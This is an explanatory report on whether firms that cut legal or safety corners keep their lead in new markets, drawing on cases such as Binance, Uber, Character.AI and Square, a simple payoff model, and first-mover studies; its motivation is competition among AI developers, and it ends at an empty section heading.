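# Do firms that cut legal or safety corners keep their lead in new technologies?

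## What it means to cut corners and to keep a lead

Companies sometimes enter a new market early, or grow faster in it, by breaking a law or skipping a safety measure that more careful rivals pay for. Corporate lawyers mostly treat this as misconduct, while business scholars approach it through an older question, whether it pays to be first. Whether these companies keep their lead also matters for competition among companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a company that tests less can release sooner. If companies that get ahead this way usually stay ahead, their rivals have a strong reason to copy them, but if they usually fall back, caution is less of a disadvantage than it seems.

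### What counts as cutting a corner

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that opened in 2017, broke a clear law. Because it had American customers, it had to register with the US Treasury's financial-crime office and run controls against money laundering, but it did neither. For years, anyone with an email address could open an account and trade. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Binance admitted that it had put growth and profit ahead of compliance, according to the IRS notice *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

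Uber worked in a legal grey area. When its phone app began matching passengers with nearby drivers, most cities had taxi rules that required a special licence and often fixed the fare, but it was unclear whether those rules covered an app. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the legal scholars Barry and Pollman (2016) describe the usual argument that officials cannot have meant to ban a business model that did not exist when they wrote the rule. Barry and Pollman add that a motivated company can manufacture such a grey area, and that whether its reading of the law is correct tends not to be its main concern. They use "regulatory entrepreneurship" to mean entering a business whose plan depends on getting the law changed. The term does not imply guilt, and they also apply it to Google's self-driving cars, which could not make money until states rewrote their traffic laws.

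A company can also skip a safety step that no law requires. Character.AI, a start-up founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers, lets people talk with chatbots that imitate real or fictional characters. It allowed teenagers to have open-ended conversations, some of them romantic, when American law had no specific rule against this. The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* reported that employees worried about the effect on children. After families sued over suicides and self-harm, the company barred under-18s from such chats, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. The company's conduct may also have been unlawful, since a court can hold a company liable for a careless design even where no statute requires the precaution. No court ruled on the point because the parties settled.

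Some firms break rules openly, while others hide their violations. *Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2018) lists openness among the factors that should affect how people judge a violation. Openness also affects how much outsiders can learn. Uber defied regulators publicly and asked its passengers to sign petitions. Binance announced in 2019 that it would block American customers, then helped its most valuable ones open new accounts through offshore entities.

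Directors of an American corporation who knowingly break the law for profit breach their duty to the company, though according to the law review essay *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026), some jurisdictions are now weakening that rule. Pollman explains that the rule has never had much force because the right to enforce it belongs to shareholders, who may be poorly placed to watch for violations and who gain from the profits.

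### Who is first and who leads

The firm that opens a market is often not the one that comes to dominate it. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, define the market pioneer, or first mover, as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and the early leader as the firm with the largest share while the category is first growing fast. In mainframe computers, for example, Remington-Rand was the first mover when it sold a Univac machine to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953 and dominated the business by 1955.

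Firms that cut corners are often early leaders but not first movers. Binance launched in 2017, years after people began trading bitcoin on exchanges. Ignoring the rules helped it grow faster in a market that already existed.

Whether a firm counts as a leader depends largely on how one defines its market. Uber is a leader in rides ordered by app but a newcomer to the taxi trade. Golder and Tellis define a market by which products customers treat as substitutes, a sensible test that can still leave room for dispute. Lieberman (2010), in *First Mover Advantage*, notes that observers may disagree about whether a firm is the first mover, a follower, or an entrant into a separate market.

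A compliant successor is a later leader that followed the specific rule the earlier leader broke. Suppose a city legalises app-based rides, and a new company then overtakes Uber while fully obeying the new law. That company is not a compliant successor, because it never had to comply with the old rule that Uber ignored.

Whether any early lead lasts depends on the market. Lieberman lists four features that can protect one:

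- technology that rivals cannot easily copy
- scarce resources, such as locations, that the first firm can buy up
- costs that customers face if they switch
- network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it

Lieberman doubts that some of these protections work well in practice. Buying up resources seldom gives a large advantage, and a technical lead is hard to hold where technology moves quickly. Cutting corners may bring a firm customers, but without at least one of these protections it can easily lose them.

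### What keeping the lead means

Keeping a lead can mean holding market share, surviving, or the owners taking money out of the firm. Lieberman holds that the advantage of early entry properly means economic profit, and that many studies use market share or survival because those are easier to measure. *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a 1997 analysis of earlier studies by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon. They found that studies that measured success by market share were far more likely to report a benefit from going first. When they set aside market share and several other design choices they distrusted, they found no evidence of a benefit.

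A large market share does not guarantee a good profit. Golder and Tellis cite colour television, where the RCA brand still had the largest share although its owner, General Electric, had sold the business because it earned too little. A first mover can also make a good profit and then lose its lead, because it has the market to itself for a while. Golder and Tellis concede that some of the pioneers they count as failures may have earned a good return before they disappeared.

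Whether Character.AI kept its lead depends on the measure. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, so it failed as a firm. Its product still had many users. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general, who were trying to stop the sale of users' chats, counted more than 21 million American accounts. Many of these may be dormant, so accounts are only a rough proxy for market share. According to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a bidder won the platform in December with an offer of just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and certain legal claims. The website and apps are to keep running under the new owner. Golder and Tellis define failure as the end of sales under the original brand name, so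 by their definition Character.AI has survived.

How the owners fared depends mostly on an August 2024 deal in which Google licensed some of the company's technology and rehired both founders. The deal was worth $2.7 billion (Fortune, 2026), about fifty times what the auction raised. Even if shareholders received only a modest part of that money, it would be more than they could get from the bankruptcy sale.

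For Binance the measures agreed, at least on the day of the plea. It was still the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Zhao, resigned and paid a $50 million fine but kept majority ownership, according to PYMNTS, and WHDH put his fortune at more than $23 billion. Counting only the illegal business, however, Binance lost money. Prosecutors put its profit from American users at over $1.6 billion, and the penalty was more than two and a half times that. But the American business helped to build a market position worth much more than the penalty.

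A useful measure in such cases is the kept fraction, the share of a lead's value that a firm still holds after authorities have caught and penalised it. If breaking a rule gave a company a lead worth $10 billion, and fines and lost customers then cost it $4 billion, the kept fraction is 60 percent. In practice, the lead's original value is very hard to establish, because that requires estimating what the company would have been worth if it had obeyed the rule.

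### How a case can end

There are four possible outcomes after a firm takes the lead by cutting a corner. This report uses market share to determine which one applies, and the other two measures to show who gained or lost along the way.

| Outcome | How to recognise it | What a watching rival would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its lead | It still has the largest share after regulators and courts have responded | Cutting the corner paid, unless penalties exceeded the gain |
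| A compliant firm displaces it | The new leader followed the rule that the old leader broke | Waiting and obeying can win |
| Another rule-breaker displaces it | The new leader broke the same rule | The offender suffered, but the offence still paid somebody |
| The market shrinks or closes | Sales collapse, or a ban ends them, and no successor of similar size appears | Nobody won, and careful firms may have lost too |

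When the authorities pursue a company for cutting a corner and it collapses, its customers may move to another company that does the same thing more cleverly or from another country. Rivals then learn to let someone else cut the corner first, although the collapse alone can look like evidence that companies do better by obeying the law.

A firm also keeps its lead if it gets the law changed. Barry and Pollman observe that such companies care little about the form of the change. A regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule is as good to them as a repeal.

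A judgment that a firm kept its lead should state the date it applies to. Golder and Tellis quote magazine articles from the 1960s that describe Howard Johnson's as the world's biggest highway restaurant chain and the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains". Somebody judging the company in 1967 would have recorded a secure lead, which it later lost. The same caution applies to calling Binance a winner because of its position in November 2023.

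### Two traps in reading cases

People remember the companies that broke rules and became giants but forget most of those that broke rules and failed, an error known as survivorship bias. Krakovsky (2004), in an article on the work of the Stanford researcher Jerker Denrell, explains why this bias makes risky behaviour look better than it is. Firms with risky strategies tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious firms end up in the middle, so anyone who studies only the successes will find that risk and success go together.

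Looking only at firms that survive can make cutting corners seem more profitable than it is. Suppose 100 firms cut corners, and ten end up worth $1 billion each while the other 90 close. Another 100 firms take care, and each ends up worth $100 million. Both groups average $100 million per firm, but among the firms still in business, the corner-cutters are worth ten times as much as the careful firms and fill the list of the ten most valuable. A footnote in Barry and Pollman's article gives a real example. It lists Uber, by then the most valuable start-up in the world, alongside the file-sharing service Napster and the internet television company Aereo, which both went bankrupt.

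When a firm secretly breaks a rule, prospers and is never caught, there is no court record and nobody writes its history. So a collection of famous cases may well understate the rewards of concealment, even though it probably overstates the rewards of open defiance.

Early entrants often lose their positions without breaking any rule, and nearly half of the first movers that Golder and Tellis traced had failed. So one rule-breaker's collapse does not by itself show that breaking rules caused it. The firm has to be compared with similar firms that obeyed the rules and had the same role, whether first mover or early leader, because early leaders failed far less often in that sample.

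Finding similar firms to compare is the hard part. Lieberman warns that a pioneer may succeed because of skills it already had, in which case its early entry was a result of those skills and not the cause of its success. Firms that break rules present the same problem. Uber ignored taxi rules, but it also had enough money to cut fares so far that at times it was in effect paying people to ride, so it is hard to tell which of the two won the customers. Merrick Garland, then the US attorney general, said that Binance became the largest exchange "in part because of the crimes it committed", and the company's own admissions make that plausible. But Garland was announcing a conviction, and there is no otherwise identical, law-abiding exchange to show how much the crimes contributed.

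The evidence therefore has to show how often rule-breaking leaders lose their position and how often comparable law-abiding leaders do. Suppose half of all rule-breaking leaders lose their position within ten years. Cutting corners looks like a poor way to hold a market if only a quarter of comparable law-abiding leaders lose theirs in that time, but a good one if three-quarters do.

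## Theory: when breaking a rule pays

A firm that obeys the rule has some chance of leading the market and keeps whatever it wins. Breaking the rule raises that chance, but the authorities may then fine the firm and take away part of its lead. Whether breaking the rule pays therefore depends partly on how much of the lead the firm would keep.

### The firm's calculation

Leading is worth V to the firm. The firm leads with probability qs if it plays safe and with the higher probability qc if it cuts corners. The authorities penalise a corner-cutter with probability p. A penalised firm pays a fine F and, if it had won the lead, keeps only a fraction k of the lead's value.

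Complying is worth qs·V on average. Cutting the corner is worth qc·V before any penalty. With probability 1 − p no penalty comes and the firm keeps everything, and with probability p it keeps only the fraction k, so the prospect shrinks by the factor 1 − p + p·k. The expected fine, p·F, then comes off. Cutting the corner pays if

qc·V·(1 − p + p·k) − p·F > qs·V

Suppose, hypothetically, that leading is worth 1,000 and that cutting a corner raises the chance of leading from 0.2 to 0.5. The authorities penalise four offenders in five, and the fine is 100. If a penalised firm keeps 70 percent of its lead, cutting the corner is worth 500 × 0.76 − 80 = 300, against 200 for complying. If it keeps only 20 percent, cutting the corner is worth 500 × 0.36 − 80 = 100, so the firm does better to comply, even though the fine and the chance of being caught are the same.

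| Kept fraction (k) | Value of cutting the corner | Value of complying | Fine that would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 200 | None needed |
| 0.45 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 200 | 225 |
| 1.0 | 420 | 200 | 375 |

At a kept fraction of 0.7, the fine would have to more than double, to 225, to remove the gain from cutting the corner. Even catching every offender would not remove it, because cutting would still be worth 250. At a kept fraction of 0.2, cutting the corner is worth less than complying even with no fine.

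These results depend on several simplifying assumptions. One is that a firm that fails to lead earns nothing, which suits a market where one company takes nearly everything. If a runner-up earned 200, and a penalised runner-up also kept 70 percent, the gain from cutting the corner would fall from 100 to 16. Another is that losers are fined as often as winners, whereas real authorities may ignore small offenders. If authorities penalised only leaders, the fine would have to reach 450 to remove the gain.

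It also treats p and k as fixed, although growth changes both. A large offender is easier to notice and harder to close down.

The calculation also uses averages. In the example with a kept fraction of 0.7, the corner-cutter has a 40 percent chance of both failing to lead and paying the fine. An investor who owns shares in fifty start-ups can absorb that loss more easily than a founder with one company. The calculation includes third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the firm's customers nor its investors, only if a court or regulator makes the firm pay for it.

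Finally, a careful firm's chance of leading depends on what its rivals do. If they all cut the corner and its chance falls from 0.2 to 0.05, complying is worth only 50, and cutting the corner pays even at a kept fraction of 0.2. A later section covers race models, which describe this interaction. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) models a related process among drug companies, in which the more profitable behavior gradually spreads through the industry. Once nearly every firm has stopped complying, restoring compliance within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have. The paper suggests that if safety testing became too burdensome, AI companies could also stop complying and treat fines as an ordinary operating cost. This is speculation, since the model describes drug companies.

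### Which rules a firm can break

The example takes the chance of being penalised as given. In *Made to be Broken?*, Lucas, Fuller and Packard (2022) argue that opportunities to break or stretch rules arise because officials do not enforce rules automatically and people disagree about what rules mean. Imperfect enforcement makes room for black-market ventures, which plainly break the law, while disagreement about meaning makes room for grey-market ventures, which may or may not be breaking it.

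Weak enforcement mostly lowers p, and it can end whenever an official starts paying attention. A rule with an unsettled meaning also lowers p, but the firm's conduct may turn out to be legal, in which case the firm keeps its whole lead.

Caleb Fuller, one of the three, illustrated the theory with the example of Zenefits in an essay for AIER, a free-market research institute. Zenefits sold personnel software to businesses and grew quickly by letting unlicensed staff sell insurance. Fuller writes that founders who are good at breaking rules know which ones officials enforce in practice and have no scruples about breaking the one in question. Zenefits eventually faced consequences for the violations and gave up its original business model, but kept the software.

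Square, founded in 2009, let small merchants take card payments on a smartphone, and it was unclear whether money transfer laws covered it. By the time Illinois ordered it to stop, so many merchants used Square that they could argue intervention would hurt their trade. The state quietly dropped the order in 2015. According to the Lazaridis Institute's *Designed to defy the status quo*, regulators in several states had objected, and Square used its growing customer base to get the rules interpreted as not applying to it.

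Aereo also relied on an unsettled reading of the law when it streamed broadcast television without the networks' consent. The networks took it to the Supreme Court, the NFL and Major League Baseball filed a brief supporting them, and Aereo lost.

Fuller concludes that a grey market never lasts, because the venture is eventually either accepted or forced out. A grey-market firm is therefore betting on k more than on p, because it can expect the authorities to take an interest sooner or later, and the outcome depends on how much of the business they let it keep. Three chosen cases can illustrate the theory but cannot show how often such bets succeed.

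### What raises the kept fraction

A fine costs a firm money but gives its users no reason to leave if network effects or switching costs tie them to the product. Buyers stay on a marketplace because the sellers are there, and a merchant that has connected its accounts to one payment company will not redo that work just because a regulator has fined the company.

These protections help the firm that is largest when the penalty arrives. *Emerging Platform Work in the Context of the Regulatory Loophole* (2021), a study of Uber in Hungary, describes how quickly a leading platform can draw users away from its rivals, as Facebook drew them from the older MySpace. A firm that is still competing with rivals of similar size when it is penalised has much less protection.

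Users can also defend a firm politically, and Barry and Pollman treat this as central to regulatory entrepreneurship. Such a firm enters a market without permission and tries to grow "too big to ban" before officials respond. They quote the investor Yishan Wong, who reasoned that Airbnb, the home-rental site, could establish itself around the world before regulators could debate, pass and enforce new rules. Losing money to grow can then make sense, because each new customer might also protest against a ban.

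FanDuel and DraftKings, which ran paid fantasy-sports contests, each spent more than $100 million on television advertising and returned much of their revenue as prizes. When New York's attorney general ordered them to stop in 2015, both replied by pointing to the hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers who played. Airbnb went further that year in San Francisco, where voters were deciding whether to limit short-term rentals. It spent $8.4 million on a campaign against the measure, more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on some 285,000 doors, and the measure lost by ten points. Uber used similar methods in many cities.

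Barry and Pollman argue that this strategy works best for a business that can add users quickly and cheaply, like a software company but unlike an advertising agency. The business should be in frequent contact with its users and know where they live, so that it can direct each one to the right politician. It should also appeal both to affluent people, whose preferences have more influence on American policy, and to people of modest means, whose stories win sympathy. An app that connects buyers and sellers can meet all these conditions.

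Whether breaking a rule pays also depends on the penalty and on which level of government made the rule. A company can keep absorbing small civil fines, but the risk of prison gives the people who run it a stronger reason to comply. Mobile-payment companies were more cautious because transferring money without a licence is a felony in some states. State and city rules are easier to challenge than national ones because they change faster and political campaigns cost less at that level. A firm can also start where its chances are best and survive losing in a few places. Napster and Aereo, by contrast, were fighting national copyright law in federal court.

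There are exceptions. The Supreme Court ruled for the makers of video recorders, and Federal Express persuaded Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, a year after the company began lobbying hard. But Barry and Pollman attribute Federal Express's success largely to luck, including a change of mind by its largest competitor.

The strategy suits start-ups better than established companies, because if the law changes unexpectedly, an established company can lose its existing profits as well as the lead it hopes to win. Barry and Pollman based this account on prominent companies, and the dispute over fantasy sports was still unresolved when they wrote it in early 2016.

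Popularity can protect a company from elected officials, who care whether voters like it, but not from competitors or injured customers who can sue it themselves, as Kang (2024) explains in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*. So the same company may have a high kept fraction where only the government can enforce the rule and a low one where private parties can. Taxi companies sued, but courts largely dismissed their claims. Record companies and television networks, which had a much stronger right to sue, won. Kang sees some value in the strategy because it forces governments to reconsider old rules that often protect existing firms, in front of a public that rarely gets a say.

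### Why some offenders are tolerated

Bargaining decides many of these disputes. In *Getting Away with It (Or Not)*, Piazza, Bergemann and Helms (2024) offer a theory of this bargaining for firms that break laws or norms openly and deliberately. They classify the response by how far the firm and its opponents cooperate and by how formal it is, from a boycott or a private talk up to litigation and new legislation.

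They argue that cooperation lets the firm continue, at least in part. Cooperation is more likely when the two sides have people or contacts in common, when a deal would benefit both, and when neither is strong enough to win outright. Airbnb, for example, offered to collect lodging taxes for local governments, and many of them then asked for such agreements. The last condition makes growth important, because a regulator has no need to negotiate with a tiny company but may prefer to do so once the company has lawyers and a loyal public.

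The formality of the response depends more on the offence. Opponents are more likely to turn to courts and legislatures, whose decisions are harder to reverse, when the harm is severe, many people are harmed or there is broad agreement that the conduct is wrong. When a company proposed a robot brothel in Houston in 2018, public outrage was so widespread that the city quickly passed an ordinance to prevent it.

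The seriousness of the harm mostly affects how long the outcome lasts, while relationships and bargaining power mostly affect whether the firm may carry on. Together, the two lines of theory imply that a well-connected company can do something widely condemned and still end up with permanent legal permission. In the early 1980s, the Italian company Fininvest built a national television network when only the public broadcaster could lawfully transmit nationwide. Competitors sued, but Fininvest had long-standing ties to the government, which first let it continue by decree and later legalised it.

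A firm can also improve its position by giving something up. Rice Business' *Where's the Line Between Rule-Breaking and Strategy?*, a summary of this research, contrasts Napster with the Ultimate Fighting Championship, which promotes mixed martial arts, a sport many American states had banned. The promoter kept its market but changed its original product, adding weight classes and compulsory gloves and prohibiting dangerous moves. It also lobbied state by state until New York became the fiftieth to allow the sport, in 2016.

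Piazza and colleagues have not tested their propositions on a sample of firms. They assume that somebody notices the offence and responds, and they leave out concealed violations. Their theory suits Uber better than Binance, which hid much of what it did.

A rule-breaker that wins the political fight can even gain from the new law. After Tesla campaigned for the right to sell cars directly to customers, New Jersey granted it only to makers of zero-emission vehicles that already held a state licence before 2014. In practice only Tesla qualified, according to Barry and Pollman. Washington State's law had the same effect, and it shut out Elio Motors, a newcomer planning a $6,800 car. A firm that broke the old rule and then won such a law could have a kept fraction above 1, because its lead would be worth more than before.

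### What lowers the kept fraction

Most changes in the law apply to every firm. When Uber's lobbyists obtained a temporary permit in Virginia, it covered Lyft as well. The firm that broke the rule has paid for the lawyers and lobbyists and shown that customers want the product, and its followers can then copy it without the legal risk. They may also attract people who avoided the first firm's product because it was illegal. The leader's remaining advantage is whatever customers would lose by switching, which is little if they can use two apps at once.

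Sometimes a regulator favours the followers. In 2018 the start-ups Bird, Lime and Spin put hundreds of electric scooters on San Francisco's streets without permission. The city responded by requiring permits, which it gave to other companies. If that decision had lasted, the kept fraction there would have been close to zero. The three firms fought the decision, partly in court, and Piazza and colleagues report that all three eventually received permission to operate.

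An order to stop operating is far more damaging than a fine because it removes the firm's lead. If every penalised firm in the numerical example loses its whole lead, cutting the corner is worth 100 even without a fine, half as much as complying. All of that value comes from the one case in ten where the firm leads and escapes punishment. Network effects, which protect a firm from a fine, make a long closure worse because every user who leaves gives the others a reason to follow.

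Such orders also hurt customers who depend on the service, so officials hesitate to use them against a popular company. Officials can therefore threaten closure most credibly early on, when few people would miss the product. Customers may also leave on their own after a scandal, and the size of that loss is a question for the studies of measured penalties.

### When the firm cannot pay

The calculation assumes that an offender can pay the fine, but many start-ups could not. Limited liability means that a company's owners ordinarily lose no more than they have invested, even if the company owes much more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI systems, calls an injurer "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains that the economist Steven Shavell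 showed that such an injurer will disregard any liability beyond its assets.

Suppose the firm in the example owns only 20 apart from any lead it wins, and the regulator sets the fine at 225, which should remove the gain when k is 0.7. If penalised, the firm can pay the full fine if it leads but only 20 if it doesn't. Its expected payment is therefore 98 instead of 180, and cutting the corner is worth 282. The fine would have to reach 430 to remove the gain.

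Where detection is poor, even the largest possible fine may not deter firms from cutting corners. If the authorities penalise only one offender in five but take everything it owns, including what remains of its lead, cutting the corner is still worth 396, nearly twice as much as complying. Unpenalised offenders keep their full gains, and penalised ones cannot lose more than they have.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* finds the problem acute among companies that sell AI-produced legal help, since many are young and have little money. They also limit their liability by contract, and a single customer's claim may cost more to prove than it is worth. A large company can also be judgment-proof if the harm it might cause is great enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that being judgment-proof affects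 behaviour.

Limited liability does not remove all responsibility. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company through which AI agents could act, notes that existing legal doctrines already let courts hold owners liable in some cases. It also cites the usual defence of limited liability, that it subsidises people who start companies. The subsidy encourages careful founders as well as reckless ones.

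One remedy is to make firms buy insurance before they operate. An insurer that prices the risk properly charges a reckless firm more, so the firm pays for possible harm each year instead of facing a bill it could never pay. The law has to require this insurance, because a firm that cannot pay its victims has no reason to buy it voluntarily. Another remedy is to use non-monetary penalties, since a court can close a company that has no money and imprison the people who ran it.

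## Large samples: how often first entrants keep their lead

Large samples of ordinary markets show how often firms lose a lead for reasons unrelated to penalties, such as a rival's better product. That rate is the baseline for judging how often rule-breaking leaders lose theirs.

### First movers and early leaders

Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to personal computers. They looked for articles and books written when each category was new, and preferred writers with no stake in the firms.

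Their first sample covered 17 fairly recent kinds of consumer goods. The results were so surprising that they drew two more samples that favoured first movers. One had 12 categories from a magazine's list of brands that led their markets in 1923 and mostly still led in 1983. The other had seven categories with a famous pioneer, such as Polaroid or Xerox, although records showed that neither of those two was first. The remaining 14 categories, including soap and beer, were too old for anyone to identify the first seller, so the main figures cover only the other 36.

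| Group | Had failed | Mean market share | Still led the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First movers, all 36 categories | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| First movers, 16 post-war categories | 44% | 7% | 6% |
| Early leaders, all 36 categories | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| Early leaders, 16 post-war categories | 6% | 20% | 44% |

In the post-war categories, the median first mover led for five years. A few led for much longer, which raises the average to 12 years. First movers in durable goods, such as video recorders, failed more than twice as often as those in goods that people buy repeatedly, such as detergent. Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change in durables.

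Only four first movers still led, and Golder and Tellis credit early entry without reservation in only one case, Crisco shortening. They think the cocaine and caffeine in Coca-Cola's original drink did as much to bring customers back as any advantage of being first. Bell came to dominate the telephone business only after settling a patent dispute by agreeing to pay Western Union 20 percent of its revenue for 17 years.

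Early leaders did far better than first movers, although on average they entered 13 years later (five years in the post-war categories). Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' willingness to spend heavily on building the market. But part of their advantage follows from the definition, since a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already led its market, which many first movers never did.

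Early leaders are the right comparison for a firm like Binance. Seven of the 16 post-war early leaders still led in 1990, when their categories were between 6 and 44 years old, and only one had failed. A rule-breaking leader that survives but loses first place has therefore done about as well as most early leaders. Even if the 16 categories were a random sample, the true share of early leaders that keep their lead could be anywhere from about 23 to 67 percent.

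### Why company databases showed something else

Before 1993, most evidence suggested that first movers had an advantage. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database in which companies described their own businesses. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*, studies using PIMS found average market shares of around 30 percent for pioneers, 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants. Estimates from ASSESSOR, a separate database, were similar.

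Both databases covered only surviving firms, which introduces survivorship bias. When Golder and Tellis left the failed brands out of their own data, the first movers' average market share rose from 10 to 19 percent, which closed about half of the gap between their figure and the databases' figures.

Golder and Tellis blame the rest mainly on mistakes about who was first. Both databases relied on one person in each firm, who might know little about events decades earlier. PIMS respondents also had to say only whether a business had been "one of the pioneers", and they put 52 percent of businesses in that group. One study based on ASSESSOR treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years before it. The early leaders' average share of 28 percent is very close to the databases' figure for pioneers, so Golder and Tellis suspect that successful early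 leaders had remembered themselves as first. They could not check this fully because the databases were private.

In a later book, excerpted by MarketingProfs, they argue that belief in being first is harmful because it leads companies to rush out incomplete and flawed products. That is plausible, but the 1993 data cannot confirm it because they include no measure of product quality.

### The reply from industrial markets

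A fairer test of whether it is better to enter first or second compares first movers with every firm that followed soon after. Comparing them with early leaders does not show which is better, because most firms that enter second never lead.

The Thomas Register of American Manufacturers, an annual buying guide that lists firms free of charge, makes it possible to compare the survival of first entrants and early followers in industrial goods. In a random sample of 167 markets that first appeared in it between the 1960s and 1980s, 87 percent of the 167 first entrants and 70 percent of the 267 early followers survived five years. Over ten years, 66 percent of the first entrants and 48 percent of the followers survived.

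Some of this advantage comes from the time before any rival arrives. If the count starts in the year the first follower enters, the ten-year gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 7. The first entrant still has an advantage in a statistical model that adjusts for firm and industry characteristics. Among followers, those that waited about two years had the best chance of surviving, perhaps because they could learn from the first entrant's mistakes before it became too strong.

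These results are compatible with the 47 percent failure rate. Ten-year survival should be higher than survival over a brand's whole history, which spans more than a century in some of the 1993 categories. A first mover can also outlive the average follower and still lose its lead to the most successful one.

The Register's categories are narrow as well. It lists aircraft lights and airport lights separately, so some of the first entrants were making a small variation on a familiar product. The sample also leaves out markets that disappeared within ten years.

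First movers' survival advantage seems to depend on how new the product is. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, also compares industrial first movers with early followers. In markets for incremental innovations, the 184 first movers survived significantly better than the 298 followers. In markets for really new products, the 55 first movers did no better than the 101 followers. The second sample is small enough to miss a modest advantage, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the Register results apply to a firm that opens an entirely new kind of market.

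### What a lasting lead depends on

*First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a later review by Lieberman and Montgomery, concludes that first movers often gain market share but that the evidence on profit and survival is mixed. Among money market funds, which are easy to imitate, the first mover had an average share of 29 percent, the second 19 percent and the third 6 percent. Boulding and Christen's *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (2003) found that first movers earned more than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less after that, because their costs were higher. The data came from PIMS and have the weaknesses already described, but the pattern suggests that owners who sell early can do well from a lead that later becomes a disadvantage.

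Lieberman and Montgomery also dispute one of the 1993 classifications. They count Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copying, while Golder and Tellis count it as a late entrant to copying in general. Reclassifying Xerox would raise the proportion of first movers still leading only from 11 to 14 percent. The larger issue is how narrowly researchers may define a category. Golder and Tellis answer that if categories can be narrow enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own subcategory, and the theory that pioneers keep their lead can never be disproved.

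A first mover with good distribution can keep its lead when the technology improves slowly, as with sewing machines. When it improves quickly, as with digital cameras, rivals can offer something better before the first mover has earned much. The time before rivals enter has also shortened. In a study of 46 major innovations cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, the average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

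Network effects protect pioneers less reliably than theory suggests. In a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, stronger network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, though they helped larger pioneers and those whose products were radically new or technologically intensive. Another study found that pioneers benefit from strong network effects when rival products do not work with each other but new versions work with old ones, because customers can then upgrade easily but cannot easily switch to a rival.

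### When a regulator must approve the product

In most of these markets, a firm could start selling whenever it was ready. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve drugs and high-risk medical devices before they can be sold, and the speed of its review can help or hurt the first firm to apply.

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found that the first device of a new kind spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than the next one. Stern estimated that such a delay costs more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

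An earlier version of the work, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 847 approved devices for which firms applied between 1977 and 2007. It points to unclear requirements as an important cause of the delay. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, so the FDA often has no settled way to test a new kind. Unfamiliar technology explains little of the delay. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. When it later created new product codes for modified versions, the first device in each code still took longer to approve, although reviewers already understood how defibrillators worked.

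For nine kinds of device, the FDA eventually published guidance on what it wanted to see, which the first applicants had not had. Approval times for later applicants then fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. Followers can therefore benefit from rules that a regulator worked out partly at the first firm's expense. Stern also found that among makers of heart devices, the proportion of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among first movers than among followers, which is consistent with going first costing more. According to the Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern suggested that firms work with the FDA on standards well before they apply.

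In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Zucker, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) analysed 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. The later a drug entered its market, the longer its review tended to take. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with 3.6 more months of review, but the difference between the first and second drug was only just over a week. The pattern varied by disease but hardly at all by firm, which suggests that the FDA was responding to patients who lacked a treatment rather than to influential companies.

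More recent data on devices look different from Stern's. Rathi, Johnston and colleagues, in *Market competition among manufacturers of novel high-risk therapeutic devices*, examined 97 new types of device that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2018. By February 2022, only 40 had a direct competitor. Among those 40, median review times for the first and later devices did not differ significantly. But the FDA had expedited 45 percent of the first devices and only 12 percent of the later ones, so faster handling may have hidden a disadvantage for first entrants.

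Most first-mover devices had no direct competitor, and when a second device appeared, it typically came about two years after the first. Drugs were similar, with 36 percent of first-in-class products later facing a direct competitor. An approval requirement can thus protect the firms that get through it, although some of these products may have had no rivals because the market was too small.

A firm that skips an approval step could gain more than the 7.2 months Stern measured, which cover only a first applicant's extra wait, not the whole review or the trials before it. Evidence from unregulated markets makes it doubtful that a head start of a few months decides who leads. In those markets, followers did best after waiting about two years, and post-war early leaders entered five years after the first mover. But these figures come from decades when rivals responded more slowly, so a few months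 may matter more now.

### No record of who broke the rules

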